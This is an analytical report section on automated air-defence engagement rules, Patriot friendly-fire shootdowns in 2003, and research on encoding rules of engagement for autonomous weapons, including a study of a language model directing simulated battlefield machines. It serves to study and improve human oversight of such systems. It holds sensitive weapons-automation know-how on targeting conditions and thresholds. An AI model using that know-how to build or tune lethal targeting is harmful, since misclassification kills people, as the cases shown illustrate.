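- has failed to answer two encrypted IFF interrogations,
- has the type "missile", "fighter" or "unclassified",
- is flying faster than 150 metres a second,
- is below 5,000 metres,
- is heading within 10 degrees of the direction of the base, and
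- is less than 40 kilometres away, in the eastern sector,

then launch one missile at it unless the operator stops the launch.

All seven conditions must be true at once. The table applies them to three tracks in the eastern sector.

| Condition | Enemy cruise missile | Enemy attack drone | Friendly fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| IFF | No reply | No reply | No reply |
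| Type | Missile | Unclassified | Unclassified |
| Speed | 240 m/s | 50 m/s (fails) | 250 m/s |
| Height | 60 m | 1,000 m | 4,000 m |
| Heading | 2 degrees off | 1 degree off | 3 degrees off |
| Distance | 25 km | 30 km | 39 km |
| Response | Launch | None | Launch |

The rule works for the cruise missile. It excludes the drone, which fails one condition even though it is carrying explosives to the base. The third track, the silent aircraft, meets every condition, but in this case it is a friendly fighter with a failed transponder returning to land.

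The radar has tracked the fighter since it was 100 kilometres away. The fighter takes four minutes to reach the 40-kilometre line, and the statement has no effect until then. On the next sweep the system starts an engagement, although the crew has learned only that the aircraft is a kilometre closer. A second statement that only alerts the crew, with a limit of 80 kilometres, would give them 160 seconds to call headquarters before the engagement starts.

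The commander can correct either mistake, but each correction creates a new risk. Lowering the minimum speed to 40 metres a second would make the rule cover the drone, but also light aircraft and helicopters. Exempting the return corridor would stop the system from firing on the fighter, but also on any missile passing through the corridor.

### What the conditions leave out

None of the seven conditions mentions intent. They treat a fast, low approach towards the base as a sign of hostile intent, but the fighter approaches in the same way when it is coming in to land. If the commander thinks that anything meeting the conditions shows hostile intent, he has judged the aircraft's intent before it appears. Otherwise, the crew has to judge it while the system prepares to fire.

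The statement also leaves out civilian harm. The commander can judge proportionality in advance and draw the sector so that wreckage should fall on empty ground. The computer enforces that boundary, but it can't detect that displaced families have since camped there. The statement gives no weight to who might be aboard.

The statement also stays active when circumstances change, for example when closed airspace reopens. An expiry time would help, but people would still have to choose it and decide whether to renew the statement.

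Crews have to make many of these updates by hand. According to Bath, ships store what they know about the likely enemy and its weapons and methods as doctrine, and today's systems do little to combine this context numerically with the ship's own sensor data. A message that the enemy has withdrawn its bombers may therefore have no effect on the engagement rules until a person edits a statement or relabels a track.

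### The Ship Self-Defense System and Aegis

*Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001), by engineers who worked on the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, includes an illustrative statement of engagement rules. The system is the combat system of the Navy's aircraft carriers and amphibious ships. The statement has one column for each of three defences: a short-range missile, the Phalanx gun and decoys. An operator can leave most entries blank, and the system doesn't test blank entries.

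In the missile column, the track must come from radar, have an identity of at least "unknown" and fly at 500 knots or more. The entry for "invalid mode 4", which seems to mean failed encrypted IFF interrogations, is 1 for the missile and 0 for the gun. Both weapons are set to fire automatically, while the decoys need an operator's approval. The entries for height and predicted closest approach to the ship are blank.

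The silent aircraft's speed of 250 metres a second is 486 knots, 14 knots below the sample rule's limit, and a light tailwind would take it over. The system also evaluates threats separately, which might exclude some aircraft that meet these criteria. But the outcome can still depend heavily on speed, which doesn't show whose aircraft it is.

Another entry, "tactical response", controls how sure the system must be that the track is real. Because clutter can produce false tracks, the system gives each track a quality score:

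quality = log₁₀(average hours between false tracks of this kind)

A track starts with a score of 1.38 if tracks of its kind turn out to be false once every 24 hours. Further detections raise the score and missed ones lower it, by amounts that depend on the sensor and the amount of clutter around the track. If the limit were one false track in ten years (87,600 hours), the track would need a score of 4.94 before the system could fire. An officer who expects an attack can lower the limit by choosing "sensitive" instead of "normal".

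The tolerable error rate depends on the action. Prengaman and colleagues accept one false alert to the operators in 24 hours and one false recommendation to fire in x hours, where x is classified. Automatic gunfire at a false track must be ten times rarer than a false recommendation, and an automatic missile launch a hundred times rarer. *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001) describes a requirement that the average time between false automatic engagements be much longer than the combat system's expected life.

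These impressive figures concern objects that don't exist. A friendly fighter is a real object, so each new detection raises its quality score and brings it closer to meeting the conditions for automatic fire. Prengaman and colleagues treat the engagement of friends as a second, very serious problem that calls for automatic identification, but their table of acceptable rates doesn't show how often the system might engage a friend.

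Just before firing, the system interrogates the track again, at least three times if there is time, to give a friendly aircraft a last chance to reply. Radio signals fade in some places, depending on the weather and the aircraft's height, so the system spaces out the interrogations to keep them from all falling within one such patch. As Thomas and colleagues describe it, this is a sound remedy for fading, but it doesn't help an aircraft whose transponder has failed.

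The designers had a strong reason to accept automatic fire, because a ship that waits for a person to approve each engagement may not have time for another shot at each missile. If each shot independently stops a missile with probability p, a ship that fires M shots at each of N missiles stops them all with probability [1 − (1 − p)^M]^N. With p at 80%, two shots at each of four missiles stop all four 85% of the time, and three shots at each raise this to 97%.

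Aegis also relies on doctrine, but over a much larger area that may contain more civil traffic. An Aegis ship can protect other ships and places on land as well as itself, so it can't rely as heavily on whether a track is heading for the ship.

Bath explains that identification has its own doctrine, which specifies what further sensor evidence the system needs in given circumstances to settle a target's identity. One rule can therefore label a target and another can act on that label. If the label is wrong, the second rule will be applied as written, but to the wrong aircraft. This did not happen in either of the two Aegis shootdowns described earlier, because the captains of Vincennes and Gettysburg made the decision to fire.

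### Close-in guns, rocket interceptors and counter-drone turrets

Phalanx is a ship's last defence, a rapid-firing gun with its own search and tracking radars. Its computer looks for objects approaching fast on a path that would hit the ship or pass very near it. This test is reasonable for something seconds from impact, but it does not distinguish friendly objects from hostile ones. During a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators blamed an officer for ordering the gun to fire too early, while the aircraft was still within range.

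Deciding whether to intercept a rocket or mortar shell is easier because these weapons can't turn, so their landing point can be predicted. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where a rocket will land and normally fires only if that point is in an area it is defending. For example, a rocket at the top of its arc, 3,000 metres up and moving at 300 metres a second, will fall for about 25 seconds and land 7.4 kilometres away, ignoring air resistance. A 2% error in the measured speed would move the predicted point by about 150 metres, which could change the decision to fire only if the point were near the edge of a defended area.

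A commander can learn most of what they need to know about a rocket from its predicted impact point. For a crewed aircraft, the same calculation only shows where it would go if the pilot did nothing. Small drones are even harder to assess because they turn, hover and fly among birds and the defender's own drones.

Recent counter-drone weapons automate much of this work. In 2025 UNITED24, the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, began raising money for Sky Sentinel, a gun turret that its developers say can find, track and fire at attack drones with very little human involvement. They also say a prototype has shot down several Shahed drones. No independent test results appear to be public.

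Even if the claim is true, a count of drones shot down shows only that the turret can hit them. To judge its engagement rules, a buyer would need to know how many drones flew past it and how often it aimed at a bird, a friendly drone or a light aircraft. Destroying five drones out of six would make it a very good weapon, but the same five would mean much less if there had been fifty drones, or if the turret had also selected two friendly aircraft that an operator had to reject.

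*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for certifying autonomous weapons before the military awards a contract, because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. It counts Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among the older systems that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. The argument is persuasive for sensors and displays, which are expensive to change, but weaker for doctrine statements, the engagement rules that a crew can rewrite in the field. Certification would therefore have to cover the range of rules a crew might enter, as well as the weapon.

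### How Patriot crews came to trust automatic mode

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls that early studies found Patriot's automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because the software handled unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use that mode.

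In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down. The Army came home confident in the automatic mode, and a 1992 paper by Hawley urging caution had no effect. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, adds that operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but that this information never reached operators' training. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

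He considers automatic mode mostly all-or-nothing, with few points where an operator can influence the computer's reasoning. He criticises its design more than its speed. An operator would have more control if they could tell the computer to keep watching a track but treat it as an aircraft, rather than only being able to let the engagement run or stop it.

### Tornado ZG710

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003 it had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit it. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The Ministry of Defence summary shows how the error passed from one layer of the defence to the next.

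The problem began in the aircraft. Ground crew had tested the encrypted Mode 4 of its IFF before engine start and found it working. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. But investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission. They thought the most likely cause was a power failure, and some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The crew had a procedure for returning without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew they needed it.

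The battery's computer then matched the descending Tornado to its broad, worldwide criteria for anti-radiation missiles. It also counted the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile. When the Patriot crew saw the missile symbol and found no IFF reply, the missing reply was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because the computer had already used it in choosing the symbol.

| Layer | What it relied on | Why it didn't stop the error |
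|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's IFF | Its power supply | It probably lost power without warning the crew |
| Computer's classification | Flight profile and IFF silence | The criteria were broad enough to include a descending jet |
| Crew's check | The missile symbol and IFF | The check met the same silence |
| Rules of engagement | The classification as a missile | They permitted self-defence against anything with that label |
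| Launch decision | All of the above | The crew had about a minute and had learned to fire early |

The battery could also have interrogated the aircraft in Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft over Iraq used, but nobody had loaded the codes at this battery. The British board of inquiry thought that the battery's poor communications might explain why, and counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. However, the codes would have helped only if Mode 1 still worked despite the fault, and a failed power supply might well have disabled every mode.

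Headquarters was the best source of evidence that didn't depend on the transponder, but the crew could reach it only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links to the battalion. The board thought that with a wider picture of the airspace the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. This seems right, since the Tornado was keeping to the published speeds and heights for its return. An early press account, Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, reported that the Tornado had missed a zone cleared for friendly aircraft. According to the later British findings, which are more reliable, the planners were at fault because they hadn't considered where the Patriot batteries were and how far their missiles could reach.

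The two governments judged the rules differently. The American investigators found no negligence and, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, nobody faced charges or discipline. The British board agreed that the crew had obeyed the self-defence rules, but held that the rules were not robust enough to protect a mislabelled friendly aircraft. Both findings can be true, because the rules covered how the crew should respond to an anti-radiation missile but left the computer to identify one.

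The time the crew had is less certain. The British figure is about a minute, but Hawley wrote in 2007 that they had less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different periods, such as the whole time since the symbol appeared and the final part in which the crew could still act. The British figure is better supported, because the board took evidence from witnesses on both sides and Hawley mentions his only in passing. Even a minute was little time for a call through a relay.

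### An order to get ready, and a battery left on automatic

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted each target checked again before any launch. They had crews put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire. This had the same effect as adding a launcher-readiness condition to the doctrine statement and keeping it unmet.

On 2 April a false ballistic missile track appeared, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. According to Hawley, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles and every other condition for firing was already met, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the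 pilot.

Other accounts, including Hawley's own from 2007, say that Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. If the 2017 version is right, the crew never saw a track of the fighter, so even a perfect IFF reply from it might not have prevented the shootdown. The track-quality score in the Ship Self-Defense System guards against this kind of mistake, but it would not have protected the Tornado, which was a real object with a good track.

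An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he hadn't stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair and attributed it to hindsight. His view is more convincing, because the officer either hadn't known or hadn't remembered that his order would cause a launch, and a system in which an order to get ready has the same effect as an order to fire makes that mistake more likely.

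*Machine Failing* (2024) attributes the Patriot malfunction in its case study to a disconnect between Army users and software contractors, and argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented it. That may be true of the software malfunction, but it is harder to accept for the F/A-18 shootdown as a whole, because a crew that understood when its system would fire could have left the launchers on standby while it checked the track.

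In a third case, in which nobody died, a Patriot crew left its system on automatic while taking cover, and the radar misidentified an American F-16 as an enemy. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the fighter bombed a radar in response. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), those in the aircraft believed the battery was an enemy missile system. The F-16 pilot made much the same mistake as the Patriot crews, by taking apparently threatening behaviour as evidence that the other was an enemy.

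The Defense Science Board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and none caused damage or deaths. Two of the 11 engagements by US batteries, or 18%, shot down friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and there were about 60 batteries. If every flight had passed every battery once, two errors would be fewer than one in a million encounters. The true rate was higher because most flights passed far fewer batteries, but a test with a few hundred friendly aircraft would probably still have missed the problem. Crews were using procedures designed for heavy missile attacks, although there were over 4,000 friendly sorties for each enemy missile.

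### What changed afterwards

Immediately after Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get that permission. Patriot launched nothing more in that war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot would have had to stop, so nobody found out whether the restriction would have prevented an interception.

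The investigations called for more lasting changes, and the public record shows what happened to most of them.

| Change called for | What followed |
|---|---|
| An IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure | Britain said in May 2004 that it was carrying out its recommendations |
| A repair of Mode 4, which had "performed very poorly" | US and NATO forces replaced it with Mode 5 around 2020 |
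| More control for operators | The Army changed the software and added oversight of firing decisions |
| A better shared air picture, partly through MEADS, Patriot's planned successor | The Pentagon decided not to field MEADS |
| Training on confusing cases | The Army added such cases but didn't lengthen training much |
| Anti-radiation missile criteria based on the local threat | No public account shows whether the Army narrowed them |

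A 2003 Army briefing urged that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". Government Executive presents this as advice to operate Patriot manually, but the sentence may be about batteries cut off from headquarters, as the battery that shot down the Tornado largely was. The briefing also recommended relying more on safe areas and similar procedures, because electronic identification was unreliable. The Tornado's crew had followed their procedures, but these protect an aircraft only if the battery below knows them and can check that the aircraft is following them.

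In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software, together with a coordination centre meant to involve more people in the decision to fire. Training for the test went badly. Hawley, who took part in the evaluation, reports that friendly-fire errors and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network links, were still far too frequent. He also complains that the Army mostly ignored these results in its request to release the software.

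Seven years later, DOT&E's *Patriot*, an assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office, found that training still didn't prepare operators for complex engagements. The Army had moved many experienced operators out of the test unit beforehand, which made the results worse. The office also repeated an earlier recommendation that the Army check its computer models by flying a test against a target imitating an anti-radiation missile. The Army still hadn't met that recommendation ten years after Patriot misclassified a Tornado as such a missile.

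By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, and instructors taught crews how to question its classifications. But operators still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient, and Hawley writes that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

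## Research on rules of engagement that machines can read

A doctrine statement can test a track's speed and heading against limits the commander chose, but it doesn't contain the reasons for those limits. Some researchers want to give the computer the rules of engagement themselves, or the law behind them, so that it can check a proposed shot against them. They first have to turn sentences written for people into conditions that software can evaluate.

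### From a sentence to a formula

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with what someone must, may and must not do. It has three basic operators: O(a) means that action a is obligatory, P(a) that it is permitted, and F(a) that it is forbidden. In the standard version each can be defined from the others:

F(a) = O(not a)

P(a) = not F(a)

Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggest this logic for the law of war, which they describe as a set of specific prohibitions, permissions and obligations. Rules of engagement fall into the same three categories. "Interrogate the track before firing" is an obligation, "you may fire at declared hostile forces" is a permission, and "do not fire across the border" is a prohibition.

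Take the rule "do not engage an unknown aircraft unless it attacks". For every track x, it becomes

if Aircraft(x) and Unknown(x) and not Attacking(x), then F(engage x)

This formula covers unknown aircraft that aren't attacking, but leaves open what happens when one does attack. "Unless" might mean only that this prohibition no longer applies, or it might grant permission to fire. If the software treats everything that isn't forbidden as permitted, as the definition of P above does, it may fire. That matches the default in the American rules. The Sanremo menu starts from the opposite default, so the programmer would have to add a second line that grants permission:

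if Aircraft(x) and Unknown(x) and Attacking(x), then P(engage x)

The software would also have to refuse any shot that no line in the rules permits. Two programmers could encode the same English sentence correctly and still build systems that behave differently.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose the base has the zone rule as well, which permits fire at any aircraft that comes within 50 kilometres and ignores warnings. If the silent aircraft is 35 kilometres away and hasn't attacked anyone, the zone rule permits firing and the other rule forbids it. In ordinary logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the programmer has to rank the rules. Giving prohibitions priority is the cautious choice, but a commander expecting a raid might want permissions to come first.

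The formula is the easy part. Each word in it also needs a value.

| Word | What the computer needs | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | The track's current identity | An operator or the identification software |
| Aircraft | The track's type | A classifier |
| Attacks | A test for a hostile act, and perhaps for hostile intent | A person, unless somebody reduces it to measurable behaviour |
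| Engage | A list of the system's own actions that count | Whoever drafts the rule |

"Engage" is the easiest term to define, though the drafter must still decide whether it includes pointing a fire-control radar at an aircraft. "Aircraft" depends on the system classifying the object correctly. The Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as a missile, so this rule would not have protected it. "Attacks" is the hardest. A programmer could define it as a fast, low approach towards the base, but the rule would then become a doctrine statement again, with the same risk of including a friendly fighter on its way home. The software also needs an instruction for cases where nobody knows whether the aircraft is attacking. It holds fire if it treats a blank entry for "attacking" as false, but may shoot if it treats the entry as true.

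### Arkin's governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed the best-known design of this kind in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. Schieman (2022) summarises the moral case for it in *LAWS and the Law*. Soldiers often break the laws of war, and a US Army survey of troops returning from Iraq found permissive attitudes towards abuse and torture. A robot would feel no anger or fear, so Arkin argued that it would only have to behave better than people, not perfectly.

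His "ethical governor" takes its name from the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It is a separate component between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. Its inputs are the proposed attack, what the sensors and databases report about the target and its surroundings, and the encoded rules. It allows an attack only if

- the attack breaks no prohibition, and
- at least one obligation, such as an order to destroy enemy tanks in a certain area, calls for it.

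The governor then looks for a weapon and an aim point that keep civilian harm acceptable. If either condition fails, it blocks the attack. It therefore holds fire by default, including when there is a gap in the rules. If the rule about unknown aircraft were loaded, the governor would block a shot at the silent aircraft as long as the track was labelled unknown and nobody had recorded an attack.

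Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in simulated drone missions, one of which they describe again in a later paper. In that mission, a drone may attack soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside designated kill zones. In the second zone it finds an enemy convoy with a hospital a short distance to the west, an apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The governor must determine whether any attack on the convoy is acceptable. The scenario begins after the drone has correctly identified the convoy, so it tests the reasoning about the attack but not the identification. A few constructed cases like this show that the mechanism can work, but they don't give an error rate.

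### The Naval Postgraduate School's mission orders

*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) proposes that commanders write orders that already comply with the law, in a form that both the commander and the robot can read, instead of asking the robot to apply the law. The work comes from the US Naval Postgraduate School and the missile manufacturer Raytheon, which paid for it. It concerns unmanned boats, submarines and aircraft rather than air-defence batteries.

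The orders use an ontology, a formal list of terms and the relationships between them. Each mission has goals, and each goal has constraints and conditions that end it. A goal can end in success, failure or an "exception", which usually means that the vehicle has broken a constraint or is about to. The orders specify what happens next in each case. For an air base, one goal might be to identify a track. If this succeeded, the system would request permission to fire. If it failed, the system would continue tracking and send a report. If there was an exception, such as the track entering a civil air corridor, the system would call headquarters.

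Software first checks that the orders are complete and that the numbers in them are within limits. It then queries the orders for contradictions and missing prerequisites. For example, a query could check whether any path through the mission leads to an attack without passing a point where a person grants permission.

The designers kept the logic simple so that they could check whether a mission was correct. The school's first underwater robot, Phoenix, used a more powerful, human-style form of reasoning in the 1990s, and the researchers concluded that they couldn't in general prove such a mission correct. Its successor, Aries, used simpler logic, which let them check every possible outcome. If a mission has eight phases that each run once and end in one of three ways, there are at most 3⁸, or 6,561, sequences, which a computer can easily check. Loops add more sequences, so the designers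 want every loop to have a condition that ends it.

Brutzman and colleagues worked through four naval scenarios.

| Scenario | The vehicle's task | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard | Find the sailor and stay close until rescue | Order the vehicle away or take manual control |
| Lifeboat | Track a lifeboat beyond the horizon and talk to those aboard | Coordinate the rescue, and give instructions in advance in case the link fails |
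| Pirate boats | Overtake pirates chasing a merchant ship, warn them, and attack if provoked | Confirm who is who, and authorise lethal force |
| Hospital ship decoy | Respond to a warship's radar signals coming from a hospital ship | Confirm the identification, and authorise lethal force |

Of the four missions, the team got furthest with the sailor's rescue. They simulated an eight-phase version interactively, with a person taking part, but left automatic testing of every sequence for later. They laid out all four missions in a simulator but wrote that they still needed to demonstrate the full method on them. They report no error rates.

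The hospital ship example is the most relevant to air defence, because the enemy has made a protected ship look like a target. In one version, a swarm of drones detects warship signals and attacks at once, which is a war crime. In the other, the drones compare the signals with other information and ask a person, who does not authorise an attack, so they report the threat and search for the real enemy. Two decision diagrams specify these outcomes, and nobody measured how often a real officer would notice the deception. Admiral Less approved the Vincennes engagement without noticing the crew's mistake.

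The designers also propose digital signatures, so that a vehicle can check that its orders came from its commander and that nobody has altered them. These signatures do not make the sensor data more accurate.

### The law of war as three formulas

In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers follow the targeting cycle, in which a commander sets a goal, selects a target, chooses a weapon, attacks and assesses the result. They place each legal duty at the step where it applies and turn three of the duties into formulas. In these formulas, MA is an attack's expected military advantage and IH is its incidental harm to civilians.

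1. If two targets offer about the same MA, choose the one with the lower IH.
2. An attack is lawful only if IH / MA ≤ p, where p is the highest ratio that still counts as proportionate.
3. Among the available options, choose the one with the lowest IH / MA.

The proposed system has two parts. The first, which may use neural networks, lists possible attacks, predicts their results, and rates each result for advantage and harm. It learns to do this rating from ratings that people gave to other results. The second part applies the legal tests one at a time, so a lawyer can see which test an attack failed.

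Suppose the silent aircraft turns out to be a bomber and there is a town beside the base. The figures below are invented.

| Option | Advantage | Harm | Harm / advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missile at 35 km | 60 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Two missiles at 35 km | 90 | 6 | 0.07 |
| Two missiles at 8 km, over the town | 90 | 45 | 0.50 |

If p is 0.2, the shot over the town is unlawful and the other two are lawful. The third formula keeps only the option with the lowest ratio, which is the single missile. But the system accepts only options that pass every test, including whether they meet the commander's goal. If that goal requires an advantage of at least 80, the single missile fails. Two missiles at 35 kilometres meet the goal but fail the third formula. The system therefore rejects every option and lets the bomber through, although it had a lawful and sensible shot. Applying the commander's goal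 before the third formula would solve this. The mistake is much easier to find in a formula than in legal prose, which is a good argument for writing the formulas down.

The law doesn't set a value for p, which is a more serious difficulty. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.6 would make the shot over the town lawful. The system also has no separate filter that checks whether the target is military, so the part that turns sensor data into a list of possible attacks has to determine this. Kwik and colleagues concede that telling combatants from civilians may remain very difficult, but expect software to distinguish military from civil aircraft in the near future. This seems optimistic for aircraft that share an airframe, such as the Boeing 737 and the P-8.

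Theirs is a position paper. They did not build the system or test it, so it has no error rate.

### A language model that looks up the rules

Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, can process rules in plain English, so nobody has to translate them into logic first. In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to control simulated drones, ground vehicles and robots guarding a checkpoint with four gates. When a command arrives, the software finds the three most relevant rules in a file and gives them to the model, along with each machine's position and status. The model then generates a list of actions. A second step, called JudgeLLM, checks the list against the rules before the machines carry it out.

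The researchers tested four small open models on ten commands, such as "send all assets to the east gate immediately", which conflicts with a rule that every gate must stay covered. The smallest model, Gemma-2B, succeeded on all ten and took 4.17 seconds on average. LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded on 80% by the judging model's standard and 70% by a stricter one. Qwen-2.5-7B failed every test that involved an unknown vehicle, several events at once or a conflict with policy.

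Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. The paper also reports an F1 score of 0.95 for Gemma-2B on mission outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with complete success because a score below 1 means there was at least one error. The machines in the scenarios watch, inspect and warn, so the results provide little evidence of how a model would handle a request to fire.

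The judge is the same model with different instructions. It may therefore misread a rule in the same way twice.

The search for relevant rules is another weak point. It scores each rule partly by the resemblance between the two strings of text and partly by how many words they share:

J = (words in both) / (words in either)

Suppose the command is "Shoot down the unidentified aircraft". It shares one word out of 13 with "Do not engage an unknown aircraft unless it attacks", for a score of 0.08, and four out of 11 with "Report the location of any aircraft that crews shoot down", for a score of 0.36. The reporting rule therefore ranks above the prohibition. If three such rules score higher than the prohibition, the model never receives it, and the judge may not either.

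Even a rule that the software finds may be badly written. Solanki and colleagues give an example of a policy that requires checking a vehicle with at least two sensors and "confirming that it is a friendly asset" before any engagement. They presumably mean that it is not friendly. A soldier would notice the mistake, but a program that follows its rules literally would hold fire on enemy vehicles and allow attacks on friendly ones.

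### Rules as clauses that run

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to govern AI in general and extends it to defence. An official registry would link each AI system to a person or organisation legally responsible for it. A "smart legal instrument", a legal document with clauses that a computer can evaluate, would govern what the system may do, and software would check those clauses each time the system acts. In military use, the mission plan would serve as such an instrument.

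The design checks an act against the law in force at the time, which would help with doctrine statements that stay active after circumstances change. A clause that permits automatic fire only in closed airspace could stop applying when the airspace reopens, provided that somebody enters the change promptly. However, the design's main purpose is to establish who is responsible for what an AI system does, which is useful after a wrongful engagement but doesn't make the identification more accurate. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions and give no error rate for decisions to fire.

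### Schieman's objections

Kevin Schieman, of the US Military Academy at West Point, thinks designers underestimate how hard it is to follow a law, though he doesn't claim that machines will never do it. He gives three reasons for this difficulty, and each applies to the designs above.

Rules vary in how much interpretation they need. An instruction such as "if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right" needs none, while "treat people with respect" applies to many situations without describing any of them. Rules also differ in whether they require, permit or forbid something. The law of war contains rules from across this range, so one method of encoding is unlikely to suit them all.

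Brutzman and colleagues have the best reply to this. In their approach, a commander who understands the abstract rule "take feasible precautions" turns it into "interrogate twice, then call headquarters", and the robot carries out those two steps without ever receiving the rule itself. Air-defence commanders already do something similar when they write doctrine statements. But much of Schieman's point still holds, because a person still does the legal reasoning, and can do it only for situations they foresaw.

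Word meanings also shift. Schieman's example is the duty to take "all reasonable precautions" in Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I, which can be strict or demand almost nothing, depending on the standard of reasonableness. He also describes telling his son not to hit people, when he meant never to hit anyone who isn't physically harming you, and then finding that he couldn't list all the exceptions. The phrase "unless it attacks" has the same difficulty, because it doesn't specify whether a crew must wait for the first bomb.

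Kwik and colleagues could answer that the law already leaves commanders to judge advantage and harm, so software that learns from many officers' judgements need not be more arbitrary than a single officer. This is a fair answer for cases similar to those the officers rated. However, the software's standard then depends on which officers did the rating, and Schieman cites research suggesting that people judge what is reasonable by the norms of their own community.

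Schieman's third difficulty is that nobody can apply one rule without the others. The Hague Regulations of 1907 prohibit killing or wounding an enemy "treacherously". Lawyers read this as a ban on assassination, which is hard to infer from the sentence alone. Schieman also describes counter-insurgency operations in which the rules of engagement let soldiers fire at unmarked vehicles that appeared to be carrying medical help. The Geneva Conventions protect vehicles marked with the red cross or red crescent, so the permission was legally defensible, but it was hard to reconcile with the purpose of that protection.

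A query over formally encoded rules can more reliably find two that contradict each other than a tired officer can. It can't detect a conflict with a rule that nobody encoded, or a permission that defeats the purpose of another rule. The language model is more likely to miss such conflicts because it receives only three rules at a time.

Schieman takes seriously a more radical reply, that a machine may not need to follow the law as long as its actions comply with it. Such a system could learn from thousands of lawful and unlawful engagements without containing any written rules. Schieman is somewhat sympathetic, but he objects that it would learn only something close to "never intentionally target civilians". Its designers couldn't inspect what it had learned, and it might fail in situations unlike its training data. He concludes that this approach may be technically inadequate for all but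 the narrowest tasks.

The compliance argument is strong for intercepting ballistic missiles over closed airspace, which is about as narrow as a military task gets. It is much weaker for a silent aircraft in mixed traffic, where the unusual cases are the ones that lead to deaths. An explicit rule is better there because people can at least read it and object to it.

### Correct reasoning from a wrong identity

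All these designs depend on how the system classifies the target. In the Patriot battery whose computer labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, each would have applied its rules correctly and allowed the shot. Arkin's governor would have found an obligation to defend the battery and no prohibition on firing. Under the Naval Postgraduate School's orders, the system would have asked for permission from a crew that was looking at the same label. In the formulas of Kwik and colleagues, the military advantage would have been large and the number of people on board zero.

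Suppose that 10,000 friendly aircraft pass a battery and it wrongly fires at twenty of them. It fires at ten because the identification software labels them as attacking missiles, and at ten others, which are correctly labelled, because of a fault in the rule software. Formal checking might remove the fault in the rules and halve the number of wrongful shots. The battery would still fire at the ten mislabelled aircraft, and the system's log would record those shots as complying with the rules.

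Tests therefore have to measure the two parts separately. Kwik and colleagues suggest statistical tests for the part that perceives and predicts, and formal and legal checks for the part that reasons. Arkin and colleagues are developing "autonomy readiness levels", which would come partly from simulating many variants of a mission and recording how a weapon senses targets, interprets the context and decides to engage. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum, and higher scores mean it exceeds that minimum. They have published an outline and an example mission, but no scores. The results would be informative only if the simulated sensors made mistakes as often as real ones, and in the same circumstances.

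Rules can also set conditions on the evidence. A commander could forbid fire unless two independent sources positively indicate an enemy, and specify that a missing IFF reply doesn't count as one. The software would then need a record of where each label came from, and tactical data links normally don't pass that on. Such a rule would have protected the Tornado, since only its flight path resembled a missile's. It would also have stopped the battery from firing at a real anti-radiation missile if its flight path was the only evidence.

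## Time to decide and the policies on human judgement

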